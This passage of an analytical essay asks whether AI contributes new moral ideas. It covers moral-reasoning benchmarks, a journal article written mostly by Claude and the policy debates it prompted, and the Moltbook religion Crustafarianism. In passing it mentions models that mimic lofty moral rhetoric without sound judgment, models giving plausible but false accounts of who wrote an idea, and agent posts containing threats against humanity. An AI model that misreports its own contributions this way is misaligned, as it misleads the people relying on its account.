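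The people who wrote alternatives had at most eight minutes to read each dilemma and write two answers, because the researchers aimed for at least 15 dilemmas in a session of about two hours. Writers could also skip dilemmas they found too hard. Their average of 66.5 is therefore a reasonable estimate of what educated people produce in a few minutes, but Singer and the women at Cornell had much longer.

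People may also be at a disadvantage in this kind of task. Kirfel, Engelmann and Nussberger, in *LLM-Generated Possibilities Shape Moral Judgments*, cite earlier research showing that people often consider only a few default options when they think about what someone could have done. They write that language models produce broader and qualitatively different sets of options. This supports the finding that models can suggest things people overlook. It is also a reason not to infer that an overlooked action rests on an unknown principle, because people may know the principle well and not think of it at the time.

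Choi and colleagues describe the two checklist raters as experts. The researchers chose them from the pool of writers because they were good at writing alternatives. That skill qualifies them to judge whether a principle appears in option A or B, but not whether Aquinas had already stated it. It is also unclear how the researchers combined the two raters' marks. They describe averaging in one place and a majority vote in another, but a majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two people.

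Three specialists with graduate training in philosophy designed checklists based on three ethical theories and used them to assess 80 items. The questions included whether the same standard would still be acceptable to someone in a worse position, and whether an alternative respected basic rights. GPT-5 averaged 89.2 out of 100, and people averaged 74.5. These scores suggest that GPT-5's proposals were morally respectable as well as different from the options, but the specialists did not score novelty.

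On Prolific, raters had to be native English speakers, while writers only needed enough English for the task, so fluent wording may have helped the models. Choi and colleagues caution that high scores reflect how a model did under their procedure and do not show genuine moral understanding.

### The moral ventriloquism hypothesis

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that language models have learned how mature moral reasoning sounds without learning to reason that way, which they call moral ventriloquism. Their test uses the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory, which sorts people's reasons for moral choices into six stages.

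The researchers gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas. In one of them, a man called Heinz has to decide whether to steal a drug that might save his dying wife. Some prompts simply asked for an answer, some asked for step-by-step reasoning, and others told the model to answer as a moral philosopher. Language models then assigned a stage to each of more than 600 responses:

| Stages | Typical reasons | Human adults | Models |
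|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Avoiding punishment, self-interest | About 15% | 1% |
| 3 and 4 | Other people's expectations, rules | About 65% | 13% |
| 5 and 6 | Abstract principles, universal ethics | About 20% | 86% |

The type of prompt made no statistically significant difference, and the average stage varied only from 5.28 to 5.61 across the six dilemmas. Kasat and colleagues take this as a sign that models use the same lofty language whatever the problem. They also found that some models gave reasons from the highest stages for actions that seemed to belong to stages 3 and 4. They call this mismatch moral decoupling, and it was largest in three mid-sized models.

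The comparison with human adults is weak. Kasat and colleagues cite the Moral Machine experiment and the general literature on moral development for their human data. That experiment asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident, but did not sort their reasons into Kohlberg's stages. The paper is also inconsistent about how far the models differed from people. On a scale where 0 means no difference, one figure gives a range of about 0.20 to 0.76, while another shows every model above 0.60.

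The researchers acknowledge that their argument could be circular, because developers train models on ratings that tend to favor appeals to rights and principles, which are also what Kohlberg's highest stages describe. They reply that a coding model, which had less of this training, scored lower, but in their table it had an average stage of 5.33, higher than GPT-4o's 5.22. They also say that their two reasoning models scored highest, but only one did. The other, DeepSeek R1, tied with the coding model at 5.33.

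It isn't clear why a model that reasons well should go through Kohlberg's stages at all, since it learns from text written by adults, whereas children develop adult views as they grow up. Reasoning at one stage also doesn't mean giving the same answer every time. A utilitarian philosopher, for example, would probably cite a general principle in all six dilemmas and still pay close attention to how they differ.

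The evidence about decoupling could be more troubling because it compares what a model recommends with its own reasons. But Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people at any stage can defend either choice in the Heinz dilemma. Someone might refuse to steal for fear of prison, or because a just system of property depends on everybody's restraint. So a researcher would have to examine the argument itself to show that a model's reasons don't support its choice. Kasat and colleagues accept that behavior alone can't establish their hypothesis, and that later work should check the classifications against human judgments.

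An experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gives better evidence that the style of moral argument can improve without the judgment improving. They trained a small Google model to write arguments about dilemmas from novels, and the model itself chose which of its arguments were best. Its choices had mostly agreed with people's on a separate set of arguments. After training, the model used words such as "must" and "should" more often. When the researchers reversed the order of the options in difficult cases, its verdict changed in 6.6 percent of pairs, down from 14.3 percent.

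After the training, the model still sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before, even when it was given the same conflict from each side. Its accuracy in matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent. The drop is small, and larger models might respond differently to the same training. But the experiment shows that rewarding good argument can change how a model writes without improving its moral judgment.

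This matters for Moral Novelty because the raters had only short texts to judge by. An alternative that mentions institutions, fairness and future generations may seem to introduce a deep principle when it only restates option A in grander terms. The checklist scores can't show how often this happened. But a principle no one had stated before would be new even if the model that produced it didn't understand it at all.

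### Proposing a principle and having reason to hold it

The philosopher David Enoch has suggested that AI could propose moral hypotheses for people to judge. A model could be useful in this role even if Kasat and colleagues are right, because people would do the judging. Similarly, Kekulé said the ring shape of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The dream gave chemists no reason to believe that benzene was a ring, but the idea was worth testing.

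People could test the hospital principle by working out what else it implies. If everyone owes what they don't need to people who need it, then a healthy person with two kidneys may owe one to a stranger. Most people would reject that conclusion. They could then give up the principle, restrict it to property, or decide after reflection that their objection was mistaken. A model could generate the kidney case as well as the principle, but its answer about the case would add little independent evidence.

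How well this works depends on how good people are at rejecting bad hypotheses. Suppose that 1 percent of the principles a model proposes are correct, and that people accept 80 percent of the correct ones and 10 percent of the incorrect ones. The probability that an accepted principle is correct is then:

$$\frac{0.01\times0.8}{0.01\times0.8+0.99\times0.1}\approx0.07$$

If persuasive wording led people to accept 30 percent of the incorrect principles, the probability that an accepted principle is correct would fall to about 0.03. If instead a second group judged the principles separately, as accurately as the first group and without sharing its mistakes, a principle that both groups accepted would have a probability of about 0.39 of being correct. Asking for principles that nobody has thought of may lower these probabilities, because people have already found many of the good ones and strange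 principles are easy to produce.

A person who accepts a principle because it survived such tests has some justification, but someone who accepts it because a model proposed it would need a reason to trust the model. Enoch has defended moral deference, which means adopting another person's moral judgment because that person is more likely to be right. The usual evidence that someone is more likely to be right is a record of good judgment, such as a friend's record of being right about whether wars were justified. A model could perhaps build a similar record on questions where people eventually agree. That record would be less informative about a principle no one had considered, since none of the earlier questions would have tested it.

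## The journal article written mostly by Claude

In August 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article written mostly by Claude. Its editors knew at the time how the philosopher Simon Goldstein, of the University of Hong Kong, had produced it. According to Linacre, Goldstein works this way because he wants to discover "new, important truths" and thinks that people who use AI well will discover more of them. Later that month the journal decided to publish no more AI-authored work.

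In his account of the controversy, Linacre describes a dispute about authorship and never mentions what the article argued. But whatever the thesis was, the way Goldstein divided the work limits what Claude could have contributed.

### Who did what

According to the introduction to Goldstein's *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Goldstein supplied the thesis and narrowed the topic. He also developed some of the arguments, edited some of Claude's writing, corrected some errors and approved the drafts, while Claude did the rest of the work.

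| Part of the article | Who supplied it | What Claude could have added |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis | Goldstein | Nothing |
| Focus of the topic | Goldstein | Nothing |
| Arguments | Goldstein developed some, Claude the others | Premises, inferences, or links between existing views |
| Wording | Mostly Claude, with some editing by Goldstein | Assumptions that come with a choice of words |
| Approval of drafts | Goldstein | Nothing |

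This record doesn't show who thought of any particular argument. Goldstein may have "developed" an argument by sketching it for Claude to write up, or by repairing one that Claude had suggested. In the second case, the idea would have been Claude's and the working version partly Goldstein's. He may also have rejected arguments that readers never saw, just as Lenat chose which of AM's results to name and report.

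Goldstein compares himself to "a heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a PhD student, as supervisors do in some fields. In many laboratory sciences, a student who did most of the writing would be listed as an author, often the first. This article's byline names only Goldstein, and Claude appears in the acknowledgments at the end. The editor told Daily Nous that it was reasonable to ask whether journals should require more prominent disclosure when AI assists this much.

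A byline is poor evidence of where an idea came from. It identifies who is responsible for the article, and editors had reasons for not listing Claude that were unrelated to where the ideas came from.

### Starting from the conclusion

Goldstein supplied the thesis, so Claude was not the first to reach it. If Claude derived it from premises that different people had already published, the result was a new synthesis, like combining the town's rule, fact and verdict from three separate documents. If the derivation needed a moral claim that nobody had made, Claude supplied a new premise. To make a new inference, Claude would have had to draw a different conclusion, such as a consequence of the thesis that Goldstein had not noticed.

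Anyone can find premises for a thesis chosen in advance by pairing an accepted fact with a conditional that leads from that fact to the thesis. This will not persuade anyone who doubts the thesis, because the only reason to accept the conditional is that one already accepts the thesis. A model asked to defend a thesis contributes something useful only if its premises are plausible to people who are undecided about it.

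Even a persuasive argument may be weak evidence if the model would have found one either way. Suppose that a model can write a persuasive defense of 95 percent of true theses and 80 percent of false ones, and that a thesis was as likely as not to be true beforehand. The probability that it is true, given that the model has defended it persuasively, is:

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.80}\approx0.54$$

A demanding supervisor could improve on this. If Goldstein's corrections let defenses survive for 60 percent of true theses but only 20 percent of false ones, the probability would be 0.75. These figures are invented, but a philosopher could get some idea of the real ones by asking the same model to defend the opposite thesis. A model asked to show that famine relief is optional could use Urmson's category of acts beyond duty and Timmerman's story about Lisa. If that defense seemed as good as one for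 Singer's conclusion, readers would learn very little from the existence of either and would have to compare their premises.

This problem is older than AI. Lawyers are paid to argue for conclusions their clients have chosen, and philosophers often decide what they think before they know why. But a philosopher needs months to defend one thesis, and most would hesitate to spend that long on something they thought was false. A model can defend a dozen incompatible theses in an afternoon, so its willingness to defend one is no evidence that the thesis is worth defending. Goldstein's choice of thesis is some evidence, because he put his name on it.

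### Ideas that enter through the conversation

The same question of where an idea came from can arise in science. Suppose a company credits its language model with discovering a new enzyme. Biologists then object that they had been studying the enzyme for years and had described their findings to the model.

If the group is right, an idea that looked like the model's may have come from people who had typed it into a conversation. Searching the training data wouldn't reveal this. The findings could have been new relative to both the published literature and the training data and still not have originated with Claude.

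An investigator of such a case would need dated records of the conversations to tell whether the findings were in the model's context when it produced its result. If the findings came up only in someone else's earlier conversation, they could have reached the model only by some other route, such as later training on conversations. The records might also show that the model added a step of its own, and a person who had supplied most of the discovery could still learn something from that step.

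In Goldstein's case, nobody disputes that the thesis came from a person. Smaller contributions are harder to trace. Suppose a philosopher reads a draft about private letters and asks, "What about someone who finds the letter years later?" If the next draft contains a principle about people who find letters, the model wrote the principle, but the philosopher pointed out where one was missing. A reader who saw only the finished article could not tell whether the model had proposed the principle unprompted.

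### Why the journal barred AI-authored work

The journal's editor in chief, Jason Brennan, had described publishing the article as an experiment. Less than two weeks after Goldstein's post appeared on Daily Nous, Seth Lazar, an associate editor, announced the new policy. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes the policy, which begins with two functions of journals: spreading new knowledge, and identifying and credentialing talented researchers. People have many other ways to share new knowledge but few to credential researchers.

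This reason would apply even if Claude's arguments were excellent and entirely new. It is compatible with Goldstein's aim of finding important truths, since he could publish them elsewhere. But philosophers can't read everything, and many use journals to decide what to read, so few people may ever examine a new argument on somebody's website. A journal could review AI-written articles in a separate section that earned nobody academic credit, so that readers could still find them.

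According to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, the journal *Ethics* will not consider work that an AI has authored or co-authored, because AI tools can't take responsibility for it. Authors who use AI-generated text must disclose which tools they used and how. The policy also covers ideas, so someone who asks a model for objections to an argument and presents them as their own has committed plagiarism, even if they wrote every sentence themselves.

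The point about responsibility is a good reason not to list Claude as an author, but a weaker reason to reject Goldstein's article. He can answer for it, correct it, and accept the blame if a source turns out to be invented. But if a reader asks why the article uses one premise rather than another, Goldstein may be able to defend the choice without being able to say why it was made.

BJPS (2026), the policy of the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, is based on a view of philosophy as a discipline "conducted by persons, for persons" that aims at understanding and not merely at producing truths. The editors call their approach precautionary. They expect to revise the policy as AI changes and philosophers reach a more settled view, but for now they consider it less risky to be too restrictive than too permissive.

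If philosophy aims at understanding, a paper written by a model can still serve its readers, who can understand an argument by following its steps, whoever wrote it. But the human author would lose something, because an author who has a model write the reply to an objection may never have to work out why the objection fails. An author who argues with every draft would lose less than one who only approves them.

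Leiter Reports (2026), a philosophy blog, published a complaint about philosophers who have two dozen colleagues to talk to but prefer to work "alone in a room with Claude or ChatGPT". It said they have lost the idea of philosophy as a Socratic exercise, in which people test each other's views in conversation. The objection concerns both manners and the quality of the work. A colleague has different training and intuitions, and may see a flaw that Claude would miss in its own draft. Asking a second model may not replace that colleague, since the AI agents that Low and colleagues studied wrote noticeably similar opinions when nobody had interviewed their users.

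### The case for judging only the text

Some academics think that editors should ignore where an article came from. In "Strokovna revija", an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, a co-editor of the *Journal of Controversial Ideas* writes that the journal now receives papers written mostly or entirely by language models. He asks why editors should reject a paper if the best human and AI reviewers agree that it meets their standards. His journal lets authors use a pseudonym if they fear threats or damage to their careers. Readers of a pseudonymous article can't use the author's reputation to decide whether to trust it, and hiring committees can't easily give the author credit for it. An editor who accepts these drawbacks for human authors has a weaker case for rejecting papers written by AI.

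In *Is it irresponsible for academics to refuse to use AI?*, Bloom describes an example from the philosopher N. Ángel Pinillos in which a medical journal refuses a paper containing the cure for a deadly disease because an AI wrote it. Everyone would think the journal had made a grave mistake, and Pinillos asks how philosophy is different.

Bloom, a psychologist, considers a less extreme case, in which a person remains the author and uses AI to find literature, anticipate objections and tighten the prose. He imagines experts comparing two versions of a paper without knowing which involved AI. If they judge the AI-assisted version better, he thinks it would be irresponsible not to use AI, just as it would be to choose the second-best statistical test. He allows exceptions for people who think AI depends on cruel labor practices, harms the environment or weakens users' minds.

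Some people who replied to Pinillos said that philosophy is more like a conversation or a game. One compared using AI to looking up the answer to the day's Wordle, a word puzzle. Bloom answers that serious scholars have to give up certain pleasures. His answer works against the puzzle comparison, since someone who wants to know whether they owe money to famine victims has more at stake than the fun of working it out. It works less well against the conversation comparison. If people need to justify their moral demands to each other, a text that nobody has thought through doesn't meet that need, however well it scores in a blind comparison.

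Pinillos's example also depends on doctors being able to test a cure without trusting whoever proposed it. Most philosophical claims can't be tested this way, so a philosopher who reads a new moral premise has more use for information about its source.

### The author's endorsement as evidence

Eric Schwitzgebel's case against AI-written philosophy, which Daily Nous reported a month before the article appeared, is about this kind of information. He argues that if an expert wrote a text, that is evidence that its view deserves attention. Readers have little time and often can't judge the details outside their own specialty, so they need evidence about the quality of the evidence. Schwitzgebel grants that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who wrote it, but readers have to decide what to read before they know whether it is sound. In his view, authorship would matter as evidence even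 if an expert and a model had produced exactly the same text. He doesn't object to every use of language models in writing.

The philosopher Dale E. Miller replied in the comments that authorship helps him choose among unpublished papers, but publication in a journal like *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters who wrote the paper. A commenter called Grumpy Logician answered that even top journals publish papers of very uneven quality, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more than any referee.

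Which of them is right depends on how well referees do their work. Let *g* be the share of submissions that are good, *a* the probability that referees accept a good one, and *b* the probability that they accept a bad one. Then:

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{g\,a}{g\,a+(1-g)\,b}$$

Suppose that 20 percent of human-written submissions and 5 percent of AI-written ones are good, and that referees accept half of the good ones from each source.

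| Share of bad papers that referees accept | Accepted human-written papers that are good | Accepted AI-written papers that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 34% |
| 0.5% | 96% | 84% |

If referees are very careful, readers can infer much less about a paper's quality from its authorship than they could before review, as Miller says, but they can still infer a lot when referees are less careful. Schwitzgebel's argument would be stronger if polished prose helped bad AI-written papers get past referees more often than bad human-written ones, and weaker if models improved until AI-written and human-written submissions were equally likely to be good.

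The share of good papers also depends on whether someone has already sorted them. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran described a conversation with someone at OpenAI who had generated about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of unsolved problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading. A reader who picked one of the 1,000 at random would have had about a 1 percent chance of finding a good one. If "several dozen" means 40, picking from those would have raised the chance to 25 percent, even though a model wrote the papers in both groups.

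Goldstein's article went through more screening than most AI-written papers. He is an expert, and he chose the thesis, corrected errors and approved the text before a journal accepted it. Readers therefore had his endorsement of the thesis, much as if he had written the article himself. They had less evidence about the details he had only approved. Schwitzgebel points out that people easily accept an approximate word when it is already on the page, and a word such as "harm" or "consent" can contain a moral assumption. If a new premise appeared partway through the article, it would matter a great deal whether Goldstein had worked it out or merely let it stand.

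Patrick Lin, another philosopher, gives a more practical reason for skipping AI-written work. Someone using AI can produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them, so readers need a simple way to limit which ones they consider. Editors have the same problem. Weinberg reports that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals and that AI has written referees' reports. The volume justifies some kind of filter, but it isn't evidence that any particular paper is bad.

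### Can editors enforce a ban?

Eli Alshanetsky, also a philosopher, agrees with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's wording but doubts that journals can require it. Editors can prove plagiarism by finding the original text, but text written by a model has no original to find, so they would have to rely on authors' promises and their own suspicions. He worries that papers by authors whom editors already trust would then pass more easily, which would undermine anonymous review.

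Detection software is one alternative. The *Journal of Controversial Ideas* has started using a commercial program called Pangram, according to Delo. BJPS forbids its referees and editors to share manuscripts with AI, including Pangram, which it names, because authors are entitled to confidentiality. People may do badly without such software. The philosopher Matthew Braham gave colleagues an online detection test and reported that they were right 53 to 66 percent of the time. Sam Duncan, who scored 75 percent without paying full attention, objected that the test used short hotel reviews, which sound formulaic no matter who writes them. Referees would probably do better with a whole article, at least if its author had not revised it much.

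A ban can also discourage honesty, because an author who admits that Claude wrote most of an article will lose a publication they might have kept by saying nothing. A commenter on the Schwitzgebel post cites a study by He and Bu in which only 76 of about 75,000 papers disclosed any AI assistance, though nobody knows how many should have. Goldstein's acknowledgment let philosophers argue about a known case. If others hide their use of AI, readers will credit its ideas to the named authors, and it will be harder to find out whether AI has contributed new moral ideas.

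### Objections to the ideas themselves

None of the reasons for a ban depends on the article being unoriginal. The complaint that AI lacks originality came up separately, in the July discussion of Schwitzgebel's argument. The philosopher Eric Steinhart wrote that AI systems did not seem to be producing many deep new insights, but were good at combining old ideas or grinding through small steps to improve old results. He was talking mainly about mathematics, and added that one recently claimed proof, if correct, might mean the systems had reached a higher level.

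Five days later, Braham pointed to a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. He said the mathematician Levent Alpöge had found it using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Mathematicians immediately began checking the counterexample, and Braham asked why philosophers should treat an AI's argument any differently. He also rejected the charge that AI only recombines existing ideas, arguing that Hume described human imagination the same way.

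Lin replied that philosophical questions usually have no verifiable answer, apart from matters of logic. Braham said that philosophers can check some claims, such as Kant's claim that several formulations of his basic moral principle are equivalent, and can show that a position collapses into the one it was meant to avoid. If all of this is "just logic", Braham argued, then logic makes up much of philosophy.

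Both are right about different parts of an argument. If Claude showed that Goldstein's thesis followed from familiar premises, philosophers could check the derivation as mathematicians checked Alpöge's counterexample, without needing anyone to endorse it. But if the argument depended on a new moral premise, they would be in the position Lin describes. So the more original an AI-written article's premises are, the more its readers would miss a human author who had thought them through.

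Even when people can check a result, someone has to decide that checking it is worthwhile. Kris Rhodes argued that an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, would be worth reading, but that for now an AI's claim to have a proof would not be. A counterexample can be quick to test, while a forty-page argument about justice may take days to evaluate and may turn out to use two of its key terms inconsistently.

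Readers can also put originality into a text that lacks it. A commenter who had asked Claude to continue some half-written papers sometimes found a passage hard to follow and had no confidence that it made sense. With human authors, this reader had always assumed that a difficult passage would be worth the effort. Jessie Ewesmont described the same experience. Philosophers are trained to read charitably, which means looking for the most sensible interpretation of an unclear argument and filling in the premises it seems to need. If a generous reader fills a gap in a model's text with a good new premise, the premise is the reader's. Lenat did something similar when he looked at AM's lists of Ts and named them "Numbers".

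### Recording where each step came from

Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful about AI philosophy than most of these critics, but concedes that reasoning may only make wrong starting points consistent. This could happen when a philosopher supplies a thesis and a model looks for arguments. They can revise the premises for weeks until everything fits, and the thesis can still be false. Readers could better judge the result if they could see which claims support which, and whether the philosopher or the model added each one.

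Suppose a philosopher asks a model to defend the thesis that it is wrong to read a dead person's private letters without their consent. They could keep a record like this:

| Step | Claim | Depends on | Who wrote it first | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breaking a promise to someone who has since died wrongs that person | Nothing | Model | Several philosophers |
| 2 | Anyone who accepts a private letter promises the writer to let nobody read it without the writer's consent | Nothing | Philosopher | None found |
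| 3 | Anyone who later obtains the letter is bound by a promise not to read it without that consent, as if they had made it to the writer | Step 2 | Model, after the philosopher asked about people who find old letters | None found |
| 4 | A historian who obtains a dead person's private letters and reads them without that consent wrongs the writer | Steps 1 and 3 | Philosopher (the thesis) | The priest's sermons contain the general rule |

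This chart resembles the one patent examiners use to compare an invention with earlier work, but it has columns for support and origin. It shows that step 3 is the model's best claim to a new idea, though a person's question contributed to it. It also shows that step 3 does not strictly follow from step 2. One person's promise doesn't usually bind a stranger, so step 3 adds the moral premise that duties of confidence pass to whoever receives the letter.

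*Ethics* requires a much less detailed disclosure. An author who writes "I used Claude to develop objections and to draft some passages" tells the editor which tool was used, but not whether the crucial premise came from it. A table of claims would be more work, though the software could save each draft and question automatically.

Such a record has to be made during the work, because if the philosopher asks the model afterwards who thought of step 3, the model may give a plausible answer that the saved drafts contradict. People's memories are not much better, especially about who first had a good idea. The "earlier source" column can also be wrong, because "none found" may mean that the search missed a source, as happened with some of the Erdős problems.

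The record doesn't show that any claim is true, but critics can use it as a starting point. They could ask whether a woman who buys an old desk and finds letters in the drawer has taken on a promise that the first recipient made a century ago. If she hasn't, the historian's case needs a different premise, and the philosopher would have to say whether the thesis still seems true without the original one.

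## Crustafarianism, the religion attributed to AI agents

Crustafarianism is a religion that appeared in late January 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks for their owners. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht had just launched the site, where agents could post, comment and vote while people were only supposed to watch. Within days, news outlets reported that agents had started their own religion. If they did so without human direction, its moral teachings might be ideas that no person had asked for, but nobody has published a record of who wrote what.

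Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an agent's identity in text files. According to *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), SOUL.md describes the agent's character, MEMORY.md summarizes its past, and HEARTBEAT.md wakes it on a schedule. These files take up part of the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can use at once. If an agent didn't save something, it may have no trace of it the next time it wakes.

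### The church and its five tenets

On January 30 a user called rk wrote on X that his agent had designed "a whole faith" while he slept, and that he had woken up to 43 prophets. He said it had also written theology and built a website. ForkLog (2026), a cryptocurrency news site, repeated his story but put the number of prophets at 64. The name "Church of Molt" refers to the way a lobster sheds its shell to grow, and lobsters were already a running joke among OpenClaw's users.

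Accounts of the founder and the scripture differ. The Church of Molt's own chronicle says an agent called Memeothy received the first revelation. New Humanist credits an agent called RenBot, which took the title "Shellbreaker" and introduced 32 verses. ForkLog describes a scripture of 112 verses by many agents.

The lists of tenets also differ. ForkLog gives the fifth as "Context is creation", but the church's website has "Context is consciousness". ForkLog's quotation of rk's post also differs from the original, so the change may have come from translation or paraphrase. *Crustafarianism, or the First Faith of Machines*, an essay on a personal website, includes shared knowledge as a "collective cache", which isn't one of the church's five tenets. Anyone who relied on that essay might credit the agents with its author's idea of a duty to share knowledge.

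| Tenet | Meaning for an agent | A human antecedent |
|---|---|---|
| Memory is sacred | Preserve saved data | The Jewish custom of storing worn-out sacred texts instead of destroying them |
| The shell is mutable | Change deliberately and drop what is out of date | Oliver Wendell Holmes's poem *The Chambered Nautilus* (1858), in which the soul leaves its outgrown shell |
| Serve without subservience | Work with people as an equal partner | The Ritz-Carlton hotels' motto, "We are ladies and gentlemen serving ladies and gentlemen" |
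| The heartbeat is prayer | Check in at regular times | Fixed hours of prayer in Islam and in Christian monasteries |
| Context is consciousness | Record events to keep the same identity | John Locke's view that remembering past actions makes someone the same person |

### What the tenets borrow and what they adapt

Crustafarianism has a numbered creed, prophets and an origin story, all forms borrowed from older religions. Its name is a pun on Rastafarianism, as is the name of Pastafarianism, a parody religion that people started in 2005. OpenClaw's developers supplied some of the vocabulary when they named files "soul" and "heartbeat", much as Lisp gave AM a notation in which numbers were easy to arrive at. New Humanist finds no moral code as such in Crustafarianism, and many of the religion's maxims are ordinary advice, such as "One truth beats ten hot takes".

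"Serve without subservience" has the clearest moral content. The hotel motto expresses nearly the same idea, that someone can serve others without being beneath them. An even closer source may be the constitution for Claude that Anthropic, its developer, published in January 2026. In it, Anthropic wrote that it wanted Claude's helpfulness to come from something like self-assured generosity, not anxious servility. OpenClaw works with models from many companies, but an agent that ran on Claude could have learned the idea from Anthropic.

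One of the prophets, an agent called Makima, contributed a verse that conflicts with this tenet by teaching that "true freedom is finding a master worthy of trust". An equal partner has no master, so the church's scripture contains two incompatible views of service. Both are old, and Makima's resembles the description of God in the Book of Common Prayer as one "whose service is perfect freedom".

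The tenets about memory and change are better adapted to an agent's situation. Another verse reads, "I am only who I have written myself to be." Jean-Paul Sartre similarly claimed that people are what they make of themselves. "Written" is a metaphor when applied to a person, but it is almost literal for an OpenClaw agent that can edit its own SOUL.md. A person who gives up an old way of life still remembers it, but an agent that deletes part of its memory file may not. The agent therefore has to weigh "the shell is mutable" against "memory is sacred" in a way that a person usually doesn't.

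Lewis found other agents on Moltbook adapting human culture to similar problems. To check where a memory or downloaded skill had come from, some modeled their method on the chains of transmission that Islamic scholars use to authenticate sayings of the Prophet Muhammad. Lewis argues that machine signatures rule out human puppeteering for the three agents in her case studies. If she is right, agents can make such adaptations without a person dictating them, though this doesn't show that the founder of Crustafarianism did so.

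"The heartbeat is prayer" adds little moral content beyond a duty to be diligent. "Context is consciousness" is a claim about what agents are, but it can have moral consequences when combined with a claim about how to treat conscious beings.

### Old values and a new kind of being

Crustafarians don't offer much argument for their tenets. One could reconstruct an argument for "memory is sacred" like this:

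1. It is wrong to destroy, without good reason, the memories that make someone who they are.
2. An agent's saved files contain the memories that make it who it is.
3. An agent counts as "someone" in the sense that matters for the first premise.
4. Therefore, it is wrong to destroy an agent's saved files without good reason.

Whether this inference is new depends on what people meant by the first premise. If they already applied it to any conscious being with a past, the conclusion would follow from an old moral premise and the disputed claim that an agent is such a being. "Context is consciousness" asserts that claim but gives no reason to believe it.

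If people had only ever meant the rule to protect humans, the third step adds the moral premise that a being can deserve this protection without being human. One could restate that premise as a conditional and call the result an inference, but it would still rely on a moral claim that people had not accepted.

The premise was already in the public record and almost certainly in the models' training data. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL pleads with an astronaut who is shutting down its memory, and philosophers had discussed the moral status of machines for decades. An agent that applied the old rule to its own files may have concluded something about those particular files that nobody had stated, but it didn't need a new moral idea to do so.

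"Serve without subservience" is harder to extend to agents. A hotel worker can serve guests and still be their equal partly because the worker earns wages, can refuse some requests and can quit. An agent has none of these rights, so anyone applying the tenet to agents has to say what equality would consist of. That might require a new premise, which the tenet doesn't supply.

### Who could post on Moltbook

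People could get around the rule against human posts. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Gal Nagli, of the security company Wiz, gained access that would have let him pose as any agent and edit existing posts. Nagli said there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a post. More than 1.6 million agents had registered, but Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners. Nagli said he had told his own agent to register a million accounts.

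Owners could also influence posts without writing them, since they set their agents' personalities and could tell them what to write about. Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Huamani that Moltbook probably contained a mix of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics people had chosen.

Such direction can make an agent's output look more original than it is, because readers judge what the agent came up with by comparing its post with the instructions they think it had. If rk had told his agent to start a lobster church with 64 prophets, much of what impressed people would have come from the prompt, but nobody has shown that he did. ForkLog reports that two cryptocurrency tokens linked to the religion reached a combined value of more than $3 million, which gave some people a reason to promote the story.

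### A study of posting times

Ning Li of Tsinghua University tried to separate human-driven from autonomous activity by looking at when agents posted. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, analyzed 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents over 14 days. OpenClaw agents were supposed to check Moltbook at regular intervals of at least four hours, while a person might prompt an agent at any time. Li therefore calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between each agent's posts:

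$$\text{CoV}=\frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\text{average gap}}$$

Suppose one agent posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, and another after gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours. Both agents' gaps average 4 hours, but the first agent has a CoV of about 0.2 and the second has one of 1.5. Li treated values below 0.5 as autonomous and values above 1 as human-influenced. Only 9,838 agents had made the five posts he required. By this measure, 15.3 percent of them were autonomous, 54.8 percent were human-influenced, and the rest were in between.

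Li also used Moltbook's shutdown as a test. The site went offline after the security breach and restarted on February 3, when owners had to reconnect their agents. Li expected human-influenced agents to return first because their owners were paying attention. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 percent had irregular posting times, compared with 36.9 percent overall.

Li traced Crustafarianism to a post at 20:40 UTC on January 29 that read, "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain." The account behind it posted at irregular intervals. After the restart, the religion's share of posts and comments fell from 0.51 to 0.18 percent. Li concluded that a person had probably started the religion. He also concluded that none of the six viral phenomena he studied, which also included claims of consciousness and threats against humanity, had begun with a clearly autonomous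 agent.

That last result is weaker than it sounds. Li could classify the first poster by timing for only four of the six phenomena. If those four had been a random draw from the agents he classified, the probability that none of them would be autonomous is:

$$(1-0.153)^4\approx0.51$$

Even if autonomous agents started viral ideas as often as other agents did, the result would have about a 50% chance of occurring.

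The timing of the founding account's posts is also weak evidence of whether a human wrote them. If rk's agent spent a night writing scripture and recruiting prophets, it might have posted in a burst and then stopped, which would give it a high CoV without anyone prompting each post. An owner could also dictate every word on a regular schedule, which would give the account a low CoV. Li takes the founding post's absurd humor as a sign that a human wrote it, but language models can easily write a parody of a religion.

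The fall in the religion's share could have causes other than human staging. Interest in the joke may have faded, and promotional posts took up more of the site after the restart. References to "my human" fell even more, from 17.2 to 4.4 percent, although Li attributes those references to suggestions in Moltbook's own instructions to agents.

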